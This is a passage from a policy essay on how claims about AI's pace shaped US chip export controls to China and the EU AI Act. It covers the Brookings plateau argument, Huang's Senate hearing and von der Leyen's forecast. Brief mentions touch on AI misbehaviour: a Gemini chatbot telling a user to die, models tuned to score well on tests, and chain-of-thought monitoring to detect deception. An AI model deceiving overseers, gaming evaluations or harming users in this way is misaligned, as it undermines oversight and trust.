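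The US government approved sales to ten Chinese companies, but the Chinese government held back most of the imports. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips and related products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, according to The Express Tribune's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). About 600,000 more H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting Chinese approval. On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said without giving a reason that the company had stopped shipping them and had no current plans to resume.

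The US government has meanwhile tightened the controls elsewhere. Chinese companies had been renting advanced chips in other countries' data centres, which the old rules allowed. Since 19 November, exporters have needed a licence to supply a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). They also need one for most shipments of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil.

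Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder, resigned as chief executive on 12 November and returned eleven days later, after Trump intervened. On 3 December the Senate Banking Committee questioned him about smuggling and about his relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a customer in Singapore (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Huang acknowledged that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China but said the company had complied with the export controls (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). The committee also authorised a subpoena for the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, in case he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December.

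### The Brookings argument

Mark MacCarthy made the clearest case from a plateau to looser controls in Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (2026), which the think tank published on 26 February. His argument has five steps:

1. Critics of the H200 decision fear losing a race to superintelligence.
2. A blockade makes sense if superintelligence is close and requires chips that only the United States has, because a delay of a few years could then give American companies a permanent lead.
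3. AI progress has reached a plateau, so superintelligence is not close.
4. The controls shut American companies out of the top end of the world's largest chip market and leave it to Chinese competitors.
5. The controls may not work anyway, because Chinese companies have built very good models despite them.

He tentatively concluded that Trump's more relaxed policy seemed right. People had questioned the second step before. The Center for AI Policy's *There's Nothing Hypothetical About Genius-Level AI* (2024) quotes the business strategist Paul Triolo, who called it a "weird obsession" to think that the first country to reach AGI would gain an edge. Triolo's objection doesn't depend on a plateau, since AGI could arrive next year and still give no country a lasting advantage.

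MacCarthy's evidence for the plateau was thin. He wrote that scaling "seems to have hit a wall", with modest gains on some benchmarks and no dramatic breakthroughs, but gave no measurements. He expected future progress to come from useful applications, such as Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code. He also cited two industry analysts, Paul Kedrosky and Mary Meeker, who thought the leading models had become commodities that differed little except in price and ease of use.

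His claims all look weaker now, because METR's later measurements point to acceleration. Coding tools were an especially poor example. He treated them as what the industry does once breakthroughs stop, but AI that writes code can speed up AI research, as it seems to have done at Anthropic. As with Sacks's post, the similarity of the leading models shows only that competition is close.

Even if larger pre-training runs had stopped producing worthwhile gains, developers would still need chips for post-training, reasoning and experiments. In July 2025, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, similarly argued that efficient Chinese models such as DeepSeek-R1 had not reduced the basic importance of computing power, because a country also needs it to run its models at scale and to find the next efficiency gains (CNAS 2025).

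### Whether the controls forfeit a market

MacCarthy's fourth step does not depend on the pace of AI, and the H200 decision tested it. The United States allowed sales of the chip to China, but Beijing mostly blocked them. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown, thinks Beijing would rather build demand for Chinese chips than keep relying on better ones from Nvidia, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). If so, American companies would lose much of the Chinese market whatever Washington did, and the controls are responsible for only part of the loss. However, four years of controls probably made Beijing more determined to favor Chinese chips, and lifting them may not undo that.

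The claim that controls do not work is harder to judge. MacCarthy cited DeepSeek and Alibaba. But DeepSeek trained the model behind R1 on about 2,000 H800s, chips that Nvidia had designed for China and sold there legally until the United States tightened its rules in October 2023. DeepSeek's success is therefore better evidence of what the original rules allowed than of whether stricter rules would work.

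His better example was GLM-5, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu. He said it matched American models at coding and relied entirely on Chinese chips. Technopolis News reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on banned Blackwell chips, possibly in data centres outside China. The two claims are hard to reconcile. If Technopolis is right, the controls had serious gaps, but Chinese developers still wanted American chips enough to work around the restrictions.

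Leaks in export controls can justify either repealing the controls or enforcing them better. In the Senate, most of the pressure is for enforcement. Senators of both parties want to pass the Chip Security Act, which would require companies to verify that exported chips stay at their licensed location. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* cautions that controls on chips and hardware alone will not stop China from developing advanced AI. That is a reason to expect less of the controls, but they could still slow China down.

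MacCarthy's last two steps are also in some tension. Nvidia has little to gain from the Chinese market if Chinese chips are already good enough to replace its own, but if they are much worse, the controls are holding China back. He can partly resolve this, because a company may be able to train one good model on domestic chips while the country as a whole remains badly short of them, but the controls are meant to cause such a shortage.

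### What Sullivan's case keeps on a plateau

Jake Sullivan, national security adviser under President Biden, called the H200 decision "nuts" and said the United States was handing away its advantage. He added that China's leaders could not believe their luck. Beijing refused to let most of the chips in, which suggests it valued the offer less than he thought, although Chinese companies were eager to buy.

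Sullivan had made a more careful case a month before MacCarthy wrote, in *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Foreign Affairs essay with Tal Feldman that the website Kritik Bakış reprinted. They asked whether AI will reach superintelligence or level off for a long period, whether breakthroughs will be hard to copy, and whether China is racing for the frontier. Two possible answers to each question give eight possible worlds. Sullivan and Feldman called for controls "to the limits of enforceability" in the world where superintelligence is achievable, breakthroughs are hard to copy and China is racing.

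MacCarthy quoted this passage but treated two of the questions as one, writing as if superintelligence would by its nature be hard to imitate, whereas Sullivan and Feldman treated them separately. They thought that if superintelligence were achievable but easy to copy, chip controls would be nearly useless if China had a workable alternative to American hardware, and otherwise a way to gain time. They also listed computing power among the few things that nearly every version of the future would require. A plateau would therefore weaken their case for controls but not eliminate it.

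The military argument for export controls depends least on further AI progress. A model that can find targets in satellite images or security holes in an enemy's networks is useful to an army today, even if no better model appears. Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, relied on this argument in her opening statement at Huang's hearing. She said she had not met a single American who thought China's military should be able to use American AI technology against the United States.

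The argument has a practical weakness, however. An army needs far fewer chips than a company with hundreds of millions of users, and it would get priority for any chips that entered the country. A cap on total sales therefore does little to keep chips from the military, and smugglers could supply much of what the military needs. Checks on individual buyers would work better, but a civilian company can buy chips legitimately and do military work later.

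Market share would still matter if AI progress plateaued, and both supporters and opponents of export controls can cite it. MacCarthy was thinking of the market for chips in China. But Alibaba also competes with American cloud companies in the worldwide market for AI services, and every H200 it buys helps it serve more customers. If models have become commodities, customers will choose on price and availability, both of which depend on having plenty of good chips. A plateau could therefore make chips more important relative to the models that run on them.

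The American lead in hardware is large. David Feith, of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, said in June 2026 that Nvidia's best chips were five to eight times more powerful than the best from Huawei, China's leading chip designer, and that the gap could grow to 17 times by 2027. Huawei's newest chip still lagged behind Nvidia's H100 from 2022. The H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory, so the December decision offered Chinese companies a better chip than any they could buy at home.

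The claim that a few years' delay would settle the contest for good fails if AI progress has plateaued. It depends on the leader soon crossing a threshold beyond which it cannot lose, and on a plateau nobody is about to cross one.

### Why the value of controls depends on timing

Controls on chip sales reduce the computing power available in China over the next few years. More slowly, they also send Chinese customers to Huawei and other domestic suppliers, which can spend the extra revenue on better chips.

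If decisive AI systems arrive within about three years, the first effect matters far more. Developers will build those systems with chips that already exist or soon will, and China's chip industry will not have time to catch up. Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, notes that many leaders of frontier labs expect scaling laws to hold, in which case superintelligence could arrive in three to five years.

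If decisive AI systems take ten years, an H200 chip from 2026 will hardly matter. Operations per dollar double about every two years, so in ten years the same money would buy about 32 times as much computing power. By then, China's ability to make its own advanced chips in large numbers may matter more. The International Center for Law & Economics' *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors* identifies whether transformative AI is two to three years away or a decade or more away as the most important question.

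If advanced AI is a long way off, controls on chipmaking machines become more valuable, because they slow the growth of China's own chip industry, which would matter most over that time. MacCarthy's argument applies to the sale of finished chips. Someone who accepts his claim of a plateau could, without contradiction, support selling China more H200s and fewer of the machines that would let it make its own chips.

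A simple illustrative calculation shows how much depends on probability. Suppose that controls on chip sales are worth 10 units to the United States if decisive systems come soon, and cost it 2 units if they come late. If *p* is the chance that they come soon, the expected value of the controls is

10p − 2(1 − p) = 12p − 2.

This is positive when *p* is more than one in six, or about 17 percent. An argument that decisive systems are not imminent therefore needs to give a probability. Someone who thinks there is a 25 percent chance of such systems soon can truthfully say that they are probably not imminent, but should still support the controls.

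The numbers are invented, and the threshold moves a lot when they change:

| Assumption | Gain if soon | Loss if late | Controls are worthwhile if the chance of "soon" exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 10 | 2 | 17% |
| Smuggling halves the gain | 5 | 2 | 29% |
| Controls greatly strengthen China's chip industry | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| Beijing would build up that industry anyway | 10 | 0.5 | 5% |

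Beijing's reluctance to allow imports of the H200 is some evidence for the last row, and Huang's admission about smuggling is some evidence for the second row. If keeping chips from China's military is valuable enough even if AI progress plateaus, the controls are beneficial with or without a plateau, and there is no threshold.

Evidence of a plateau should lower *p*, but usually by less than people assume. Suppose someone starts with a 40 percent chance that decisive systems will arrive soon, then sees a year of disappointing models, which they consider twice as likely if those systems are far off. Their estimate should fall to 25 percent, which is still above one in six. MacCarthy never gave a probability, but he might well have put it below one in six, in which case these numbers would support the relaxed policy. The acceleration that METR has since reported should raise the estimate.

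### What moved the decisions

Beliefs about the pace of AI helped to create the controls. MacCarthy cites Chris Miller, who wrote *Chip War*, as saying that officials tightened the controls because they expected more computing power to keep producing better AI. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* says that after ChatGPT appeared, the idea became popular in Washington that AGI was close, would arrive suddenly and would give the winner lasting dominance.

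Doubts about those ideas may then have loosened the controls. *Is AI hitting a wall?* (Heikkilä, Bradshaw and colleagues, Financial Times, 2025) reported that suspicions of a slowdown were starting to influence American trade policy. It pointed out that Trump had reached his deal with Huang on the H20 soon after Sacks's August post. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute told the newspaper that the administration's new approach was "likely" due to a different belief about the chance of a sudden takeoff.

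GPT-5 and the post appeared too late to have changed the policy. The administration had already repealed Biden's rule on worldwide chip exports in May 2025 and promised Nvidia its H20 licences in July. Sacks may have been sceptical about AGI before the post, and this may have influenced him in private. But McBride was inferring a belief from the policy, and no official has said on record that the licences followed from a slowdown.

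There is better evidence that diplomacy played a part in allowing the chip sales. Lutnick said in July 2025 that the H20 sales were part of a trade deal with China over rare-earth magnets. The Express Tribune notes that the H200 announcement followed Trump's October summit with Xi Jinping and months of lobbying by Huang. Trump justified the H200 decision by citing national security, American jobs and keeping the lead in AI.

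The money mattered more to Nvidia than to the Treasury, since a quarter of $2.4 billion is $600 million, a trivial sum for the federal government. Phenomenal World (2025) attributes the change of policy to technology companies that had earned as much as they could under the controls, and to China's progress despite those controls. When the administration asked for comments on its AI strategy in March 2025, no major technology company dared to propose giving China access to leading American hardware.

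Warren suggested a worse explanation for Trump's approval of the sales. *An Edit of Jensen Huang Testimony* (Decoding Fox News, 2026) reports that she told the committee Huang had given $1 million to Trump's inauguration and another $1 million to dine with him, and that Nvidia had pledged $25 million for the White House ballroom. *Nvidia Reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO After Trump Intervention* (China Money Network, 2026) reports that Trump also owns between $11 million and $55 million of Nvidia stock, though the White House says outside institutions manage his portfolio independently. These are good reasons to investigate, but they do not show why Trump approved the sales.

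Huang himself has not relied on a claim that AI progress is slowing. In April 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country". In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026), he says that America must win the global AI competition. He wants the world's AI to run on American technology, and the United States to get the most advanced chips first and have access to more of them than any other country.

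A plateau would also be very bad for Nvidia, whose customers buy so many chips because they expect AI to keep improving. Tim Scott, the committee's Republican chairman, opened the hearing by saying that someone would win the race to control machine intelligence and that losing was not an option. He and Huang agree about how much AI matters but disagree about whether selling chips to China helps America win.

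MacCarthy wrote after Trump had made both decisions, so his article could only defend them. He thought it clear that Washington would keep loosening the controls, but nine months later it tightened them, apparently for reasons other than a changed forecast of AI progress. The Commerce Department said in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that it wanted to stop companies from getting round the existing limits by renting chips abroad. It acted in the week after Huang resigned, when Congress was already asking how Nvidia's chips had reached China.

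## Claims about the pace of AI in European lawmaking

European governments and companies have also pushed for weaker or later AI rules since 2023, but have hardly ever argued that AI was slowing down. They said that the rules would hurt European companies, that the law should cover uses of AI rather than the models themselves, or that technical standards were not ready. The best-known European claim about the pace of AI came from Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, who said in 2025 that it was very fast when she argued for a more flexible EU budget. The scientists who objected to her claim wanted closer scrutiny of AI companies.

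### Duties for general-purpose models

The Council, which represents the member states' governments, and the European Parliament added the chapter on general-purpose models to the EU AI Act, according to *AI Act* (2025), a timeline by the Parliament's research service. Anyone who puts such a model on the EU market must document how they built and tested it, give information to businesses that build on it, have a policy for respecting copyright, and publish a summary of the training data. For free and open-source models, usually only the last two duties apply.

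The Act imposes stricter duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm across the EU. A model falls into this category if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Nobody can measure these capabilities before training, so the Act presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the Californian figure. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks and can then argue that the model poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, for example because many businesses use it, and can change the threshold as chips and algorithms improve.

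Developers of these models must test them, including by trying to provoke dangerous behaviour. They must also reduce the systemic risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

These rules do not depend on a forecast that AI will keep improving. The definition compares each model with the best ones available, so if progress stopped, the leading developers would still have to comply, and so would every company that caught up with them.

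The number of models above the threshold has grown quickly. In March 2024, just before Parliament approved the Act, Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), which campaigns against corporate lobbying, wrote that only GPT-4 had crossed the threshold, although Google's Gemini Ultra probably had too. Epoch AI counted more than 30 such models by mid-2025. Heim and Koessler's estimate of $70 million for 10²⁶ operations implies that a training run at the EU's threshold cost only about $7 million in 2024, so the Act was always going to cover many companies besides the leaders.

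The duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission gained the power to enforce them only a year later, on the day Euronews published *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). McNeil (2026) reported in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* that the Commission has a new team of 38 people to deal with growing AI risks.

### The dispute of November 2023

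The three largest EU countries tried to keep binding duties of this kind out of the Act. In June 2023 Parliament had voted to regulate all foundation models, a common name at the time for general-purpose models. The Commission then suggested a two-tier compromise, with light duties for most models and stricter duties for the most capable.

Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI* reported that France, Germany and Italy circulated a paper on 18 November that rejected the compromise. They wanted developers to follow a code of conduct and publish technical data sheets about their models, including the results of studies on bias. Authorities would be able to impose penalties only after repeated breaches.

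Most of the debate was about European companies. Germany had Aleph Alpha, and France had Mistral AI, which was seven months old. The German economy minister, Robert Habeck, said "if Europe has the best regulation but no European companies, we haven't won much", according to TIME's *E.U.’s AI Regulation Could Be Softened After Pushback From Biggest Members*. Cédric O, a former French digital minister who by then advised Mistral and owned part of it, warned that the Act could "kill" the company. He had also helped organise a letter in which more than 150 executives said Parliament's version would make Europe fall behind the United States.

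A slowdown would weaken this argument, because falling behind matters most when a technology is important and moving fast. French President Emmanuel Macron had announced €500 million for AI "champions" that June, and Germany was almost doubling its public funding for AI research, to nearly €1 billion over two years. Both governments would have struggled to defend this spending if they had also said AI was stalling.

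A weakness of the argument was that the two-tier plan would have placed the strictest duties on the most capable models, which in 2023 were American. Mistral and Aleph Alpha would have faced these duties only after catching up, as they hoped to do.

The three governments also wrote that the risks lay in how people applied AI and not in the technology itself. The chief executives of Mistral and Aleph Alpha, Arthur Mensch and Jonas Andrulis, said much the same. Corporate Europe Observatory reports that Aleph Alpha made this point in its lobbying papers and that the German government adopted it. Casado later made a similar case in the United States.

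Regulating uses of AI works well when the company using a model can control the risk. A bank that builds a loan assistant on GPT-4 can check its decisions for bias, but it cannot see what data OpenAI collected or repair the underlying model. More than 50 experts and institutions signed a report by the AI Now Institute, an American research organisation, which argued that some harms, such as privacy violations during data collection, happen while a developer is building the model. Rules on applications come too late to prevent those harms. This dispute is about who can best prevent a harm, which depends little on the pace of AI.

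Only one of the arguments was about timing. A spokesperson for Germany's representation in Brussels told TIME that regulating foundation models "too much too early" would hinder innovation. The French finance minister, Bruno Le Maire, said that "before regulating, we must innovate". Their argument resembles LeCun's case for waiting, but neither said that AI was weak or improving slowly. They seem to have worried more that Europe's AI industry was young than that the technology was immature.

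So a slowdown claim played no visible part in the dispute. People's opinions about the pace of AI also did not predict which side they took. Bengio, who feared that AI would become dangerously powerful, and Marcus, who had been saying since 2022 that it was hitting a wall, both criticised the attempt to weaken the rules.

There is better evidence that governments were protecting national companies. Meyer (2023), in *Europe's quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt*, thought that their motives were domestic, and Habeck had practically said so. France had proposed regulating foundation models whatever their use in May 2022, before ChatGPT was released and before Mistral existed. AI improved greatly over the next 18 months, so a belief that progress had slowed is very unlikely to explain why France changed its mind.

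O changed his mind as well. Corporate Europe Observatory reports that he said "we need more regulation" as a minister in 2022. It also documents how easily the two startups reached senior politicians. Aleph Alpha had 12 meetings with German ministers and state secretaries between June and November 2023, and representatives of Mistral, which had 22 employees, dined with Macron. These contacts show that the companies had unusual access, but not that the ministers doubted their own arguments about competitiveness.

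Negotiators reached a deal in December after 36 hours of talks. Corporate Europe Observatory calls the result a victory for the companies because most of the binding duties that Parliament wanted, such as checks on fundamental rights, were dropped. Mensch called the final Act "perfectly manageable". But the three governments got only about half of what they wanted, because the Act includes a stricter tier for the most capable models, with fines, and they had opposed such a tier.

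The argument about European independence looked weaker two months later, when Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft that included a €15 million investment. Several Green members of Parliament asked the Commission to examine whether Mistral had lobbied on Microsoft's behalf.

### Briefings against the "wall"

The press reports about disappointing new models in November 2024 gave European policymakers a more direct reason to wonder whether AI was slowing. CFG, a think tank in Brussels, responded with the briefing that described post-training and runtime compute. The briefing compared AI with the car industry about fifteen years earlier, when combustion engines were improving more slowly but the first hybrids and electric cars were arriving.

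CFG accepted that the gains from pre-training might be shrinking. It concluded that the future had become harder to predict, because companies would look for new methods and keep them secret, and some might pull well ahead of others. Regulators would then have to deal with several ways of building AI at once.

CFG asked whether the Act's compute threshold, which counts only training, should also count inference. It also recommended research on chains of thought, the intermediate steps that reasoning models write out, because regulators might be able to use them to detect deception or bias. In both suggestions, CFG treated a slowdown in one method as a reason to update the rules rather than drop them.

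In early 2025 the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, published *Beyond the AI hype*, a primer for policymakers and their staff. It answers common doubts about AI, including some raised by policymakers. In response to the claim that AI is reaching fundamental limits, the Centre says that technologies often advance through a series of S-curves, in which a new method takes over as the old one flattens. It adds that OpenAI's newer reasoning models had raised the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, from 2 percent to 25 percent, and that there would probably be enough chips, data and electricity to continue scaling until at least 2030.

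The primer agrees with sceptics that some AI startups are overvalued, that companies can tune their models to do well on tests, and that models do not consistently make up fewer facts as they improve. It also says the next change of method may be less smooth. This closely resembles Ge and colleagues' model with two sigmoids.

Some of the primer's evidence was poor. It cites a study in which scientists who used AI discovered 44 percent more materials, but in May 2025 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where the study's author had been a student, said it had no confidence in the data. The primer's main conclusion, that claims of a fundamental barrier were premature, has held up much better.

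The think tank expected AI to transform society within years, not decades, and called for "responsible action, not reckless acceleration". The Act was already law, so the briefings could affect mostly how the Commission applied and amended it.

### Von der Leyen's forecast

On 20 May 2025, von der Leyen made a considerably stronger claim than the think tank. She said that when the EU negotiated its current budget, "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050" (von der Leyen, 2025, *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference*). She continued: "Now we expect this to happen already next year."

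Von der Leyen was arguing for a more flexible budget. The EU commits 90 percent of its seven-year budget in advance, and its flexible funds amounted to less than 4 percent. She said that nobody could know where innovation would lead by the end of the next budget, and made the same point about storms, floods and heatwaves. This argument requires only that the future be uncertain, because a flexible budget would let the EU move money out of AI if progress stalled as easily as it could move money in. But in the same speech she proposed a Competitiveness Fund that would invest in AI and other strategic industries, and the forecast about AI made that spending look more urgent.

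The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a campaign group, asked the Commission for the documents behind the forecast and received an answer about three months later. According to L'Indipendente's *La Commissione Europea si allinea ufficialmente alla voce delle Big Tech* (2025), the Commission cited its staff's professional knowledge and an analysis of the scientific literature. It named Amodei of Anthropic, Huang of Nvidia, Altman of OpenAI, and Bengio.

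On 10 November 2025 the ICCL published an open letter asking von der Leyen to withdraw the statement. The letter initially had 73 signatories, according to MLex's *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement* (2025), and the number passed 200 within days. The letter's opening, reproduced in peberanek's *AI a velká očekávání (4)* (2025), calls the forecast "unscientific and inaccurate". It says the executives' statements were marketing, "driven by profit-motive and ideology", and that repeating them without independent checks would damage Europe's credibility and feed a speculative bubble.

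The signatories were also worried about regulation. The Commission enforces rules on AI companies and buys their products, so its staff need to be able to judge what those companies say. According to CADE's *Scientists urge European Commission to retract “unscientific” AI claims*, the signatories asked for a retraction, rigorous checks on future claims about AI, and access to independent scientific advice.

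The Commission did not retract the forecast. According to RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*, a spokesperson said it was "not predicting human-level AI next year" and was claiming only that progress was faster than older forecasts had suggested. The spokesperson added that planning had to stay flexible and allow for different scenarios.

This position was reasonable, but it did not quite match what von der Leyen had said, since "We expect this to happen already next year" is a prediction. But the spokesperson had a fair point about its content, because von der Leyen had said that AI would approach human reasoning, not equal it. MLex and L'Indipendente both changed "approach" to "reach", which makes the forecast sound bolder.

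The letter's account of the sources was also incomplete. Its opening names the three executives but omits Bengio, who had no AI products to sell and had spent years warning about the technology's dangers. His inclusion among the sources does not show that he had predicted human reasoning by 2026, but it makes it harder to say that the Commission listened only to salespeople.

Better evidence was available in a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, which *Beyond the AI hype* also cites. The combined forecast gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, compared with 2060 in the forecast a year earlier. This supports the spokesperson's statement that forecasts had moved closer, but not the date of "next year", unless approaching human reasoning means something much less demanding than outperforming people at every task.

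The forecast has proved more accurate than the letter. In late 2026 the best models can solve well-specified problems in mathematics and programming that are too hard for most experts, but they are much weaker at understanding the physical world. So AI did approach human reasoning in 2026 if the phrase covers problems with checkable answers, but not if it means reasoning as well as a person about everything.

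The signatories were right that the Commission had checked its claim badly, even though the forecast turned out fairly well. They had less reason to call the claim inaccurate, because no one in 2025 could know what models would do the following year. The ICCL also found that the Commission's answer contained at least one link generated by ChatGPT, another sign of carelessness. It complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions, and the Commission replied that its staff used AI with human oversight, according to RTÉ's *ICCL files complaint against European Commission over use of ChatGPT*.

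The two sides in this dispute used claims about pace in the opposite way from Chau in City Journal. The claim of fast progress supported public investment in AI, while the sceptics wanted more control over AI. Walsh (2025) reported in *Politicians like experts, AI has visionaries, and that's a problem* that Kris Shrishak of the ICCL, who signed the letter, also wanted politicians to deal with harms that AI was already causing, such as discrimination and privacy violations.

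A week after the letter, Shrishak and Birhane argued in *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course* (2025) that the same expectations had already entered EU policy. The Commission's AI Continent plan expected the next generation of models to bring "a leap in capabilities, towards Artificial General Intelligence". Its Apply AI strategy told organisations to consider AI as a possible solution whenever they made strategic decisions. The EU also wanted to triple its data-centre capacity within five to seven years. Data centres already used 22 percent of Ireland's electricity in 2024.

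In these examples, officials used a claim of rapid progress to promote AI, but it is harder to attribute the costs to that claim. Shrishak and Birhane mention that the Commission paid Amazon and Microsoft nearly €200 million for cloud services, but it did so between 2020 and 2024, before the speech. They also mention the Commission's own chatbot, which was expected to cost about €7 million over three years, a trivial amount in the EU budget.

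Von der Leyen later gave a different reason for spending on AI, one that does not depend on whether AI keeps improving. In June 2026 the Commission proposed a package on chips, cloud computing and AI that aimed for about €422 billion of investment over ten years, as Fortune (2026) reported. Von der Leyen said that Europe could not risk depending on others for the technology behind its hospitals and energy grids.

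### The campaign to delay the Act

While von der Leyen was predicting rapid progress, companies were asking the Commission to postpone the Act. In July 2025 more than 40 European firms, including Airbus, Mistral and the chip-machine maker ASML, called for a two-year pause. They said that unclear and overlapping rules were making Europe less competitive. Ulf Kristersson, the Swedish prime minister, had asked for a pause in June because the technical standards were not ready.

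The Commission refused at first. In September, Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister who wrote an influential 2024 report on European competitiveness, said that the EU should pause the next stage of the Act until it better understood the drawbacks. His argument was based on uncertainty about the law's effects, not on slow progress in AI.

Two months later the Commission changed its mind. On 19 November 2025, nine days after the scientists' letter, it proposed changes to EU digital law, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The part on AI, the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed the rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that sorts job applications or decides who gets a loan. The Commission originally wanted these rules to start once the necessary standards were available, or by a final deadline at the latest, but legislators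 replaced this with fixed dates.

Parliament approved the changes on 16 June 2026, and the Council did so at the end of the month. The Omnibus took effect on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk rules would have started to apply.

| Rules | Original start | Start after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | Unchanged |
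| Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring software | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as some medical devices | August 2027 | August 2028 |
| Ban on AI that makes non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material | None | December 2026 |

Officials gave two main reasons for the delay. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, says that the Commission wanted to cut paperwork and make the EU more competitive in technology. In *AI Act* (2026), the European Parliament said it was helping companies to comply while keeping the law's main provisions.

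The other reason was missing standards, which the Omnibus gives as one of the grounds for postponement. A harmonised standard translates a general legal duty into technical steps, and a company that follows them is presumed to comply. Without standards, each company has to work out what, for example, an adequate level of accuracy is, and risks getting it wrong.

The lack of finished standards was a real problem. The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies to write them in May 2023. The European Parliament's research service reports that the bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on how AI companies should manage quality, and were still working on the rest. But company employees do much of the work on standards committees, so postponing the rules also gives some companies less reason to finish the standards quickly.

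Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the EU has only given itself more time. She thinks the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems and the changes are mostly cosmetic. Like the officials she criticises, she bases her case on the burden of the rules, not on a forecast of AI progress.

A belief that AI was slowing would also poorly explain which rules the EU chose to delay. The rules for general-purpose models depend most on expectations about future capabilities, and the Omnibus did not change their dates. It also gave the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, more enforcement powers, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026). The delayed rules address harms that software can already cause, such as unfairly rejecting a job applicant, and those harms would continue even if AI stopped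 improving.

Missing standards do not fully explain the choice either. By October 2026 the duties for general-purpose models already applied, although the Commission had not requested standards for those models. Instead, the Commission points developers to a voluntary code of practice, which gives them practical guidance but not the legal presumption that they comply.

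## Slower progress as an argument for regulation

Some people who want stricter AI rules also cite slower progress, in two separate ways. The Center for AI Policy argued that a slowdown would give legislators time to prepare for superintelligence, and that they should use that time. Critics such as Gary Marcus argue that companies have oversold AI, so the law should deal with the harms AI already causes and the claims companies make to sell it. The scientists who wrote to von der Leyen about her forecast had a similar complaint.

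### Time for Congress to use

The Center for AI Policy published its article on 20 November 2024, soon after the press reports of disappointing new models. The article doubted the reports and pointed to Sutskever's commercial interest. It also distinguished a slowdown in progress from a change in the relationship between spending and performance. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, had said that more advanced models might become too expensive to develop. If investors stop paying for larger models, progress slows, but that relationship may stay the same.

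If the reports were right, the Center for AI Policy wrote, superintelligence would most likely arrive in the mid-2030s instead of 2027 or 2028. It took its reasoning from *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. Developers scaled up by a factor of about 10,000 between GPT-2, which could barely write a few coherent sentences, and GPT-4, which did well in school exams. The Center reasoned that another increase of that size should produce a model as good as the best machine-learning researchers, and that a thousand copies of it could then speed up AI research enormously. Chip shortages and failed training runs would only delay this.

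The Center did not explain how it arrived at the mid-2030s, but a rough calculation gives a similar date. Training compute was growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, a 10,000-fold increase over GPT-4 would take 6.6 years, until late 2029. If growth fell to twofold a year, it would take 13.3 years, until 2036.

That calculation covers only a slowdown in spending. Sutskever had said that larger pre-training runs no longer brought much improvement. If he was right, another 10,000-fold increase would not bring another leap like the last one. The Center therefore assumed he was wrong when it calculated the later date, although it offered that date to readers who believed him. Developers have since found other methods that work, which makes the date more plausible, but the Center did not base its argument on those methods.

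It concluded that Congress should pass safety legislation "now". Evidence about the pace of AI progress could weaken that conclusion only if it pointed to a very long delay. If Congress had started in November 2024 and taken 28 months, as California did, the law would have taken effect in March 2027, nine months before the end of the year in which the Center thought superintelligence might arrive. If superintelligence were not due until mid-2035, Congress could have started in early 2033 and still finished in time. A slowdown therefore makes it more likely that a law will be ready in time, but it also makes the law less urgent.

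A mid-2030s date justifies acting now only if some necessary step takes much longer than passing a law. Research into making AI safe, which the Center also wanted to speed up, might be such a step. If that research takes ten years, the government should start at once. But the Center did not estimate how long the research would take, and its main evidence that the United States was unprepared was an incident in which Google's Gemini told a user to die. The incident was disturbing, but it is very weak evidence of how hard it will be to control a superintelligence.

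The Center later publicised METR's finding that AI's ability to complete tasks on its own was accelerating, which is an even stronger reason to legislate soon. Both fast and slow progress thus favour early legislation. There is nothing wrong with this in itself, since people buy fire insurance without forecasting a fire, but it means that the Center's argument depends little on reports of a slowdown. Its opponents would do better to dispute the law's cost or whether it would help.

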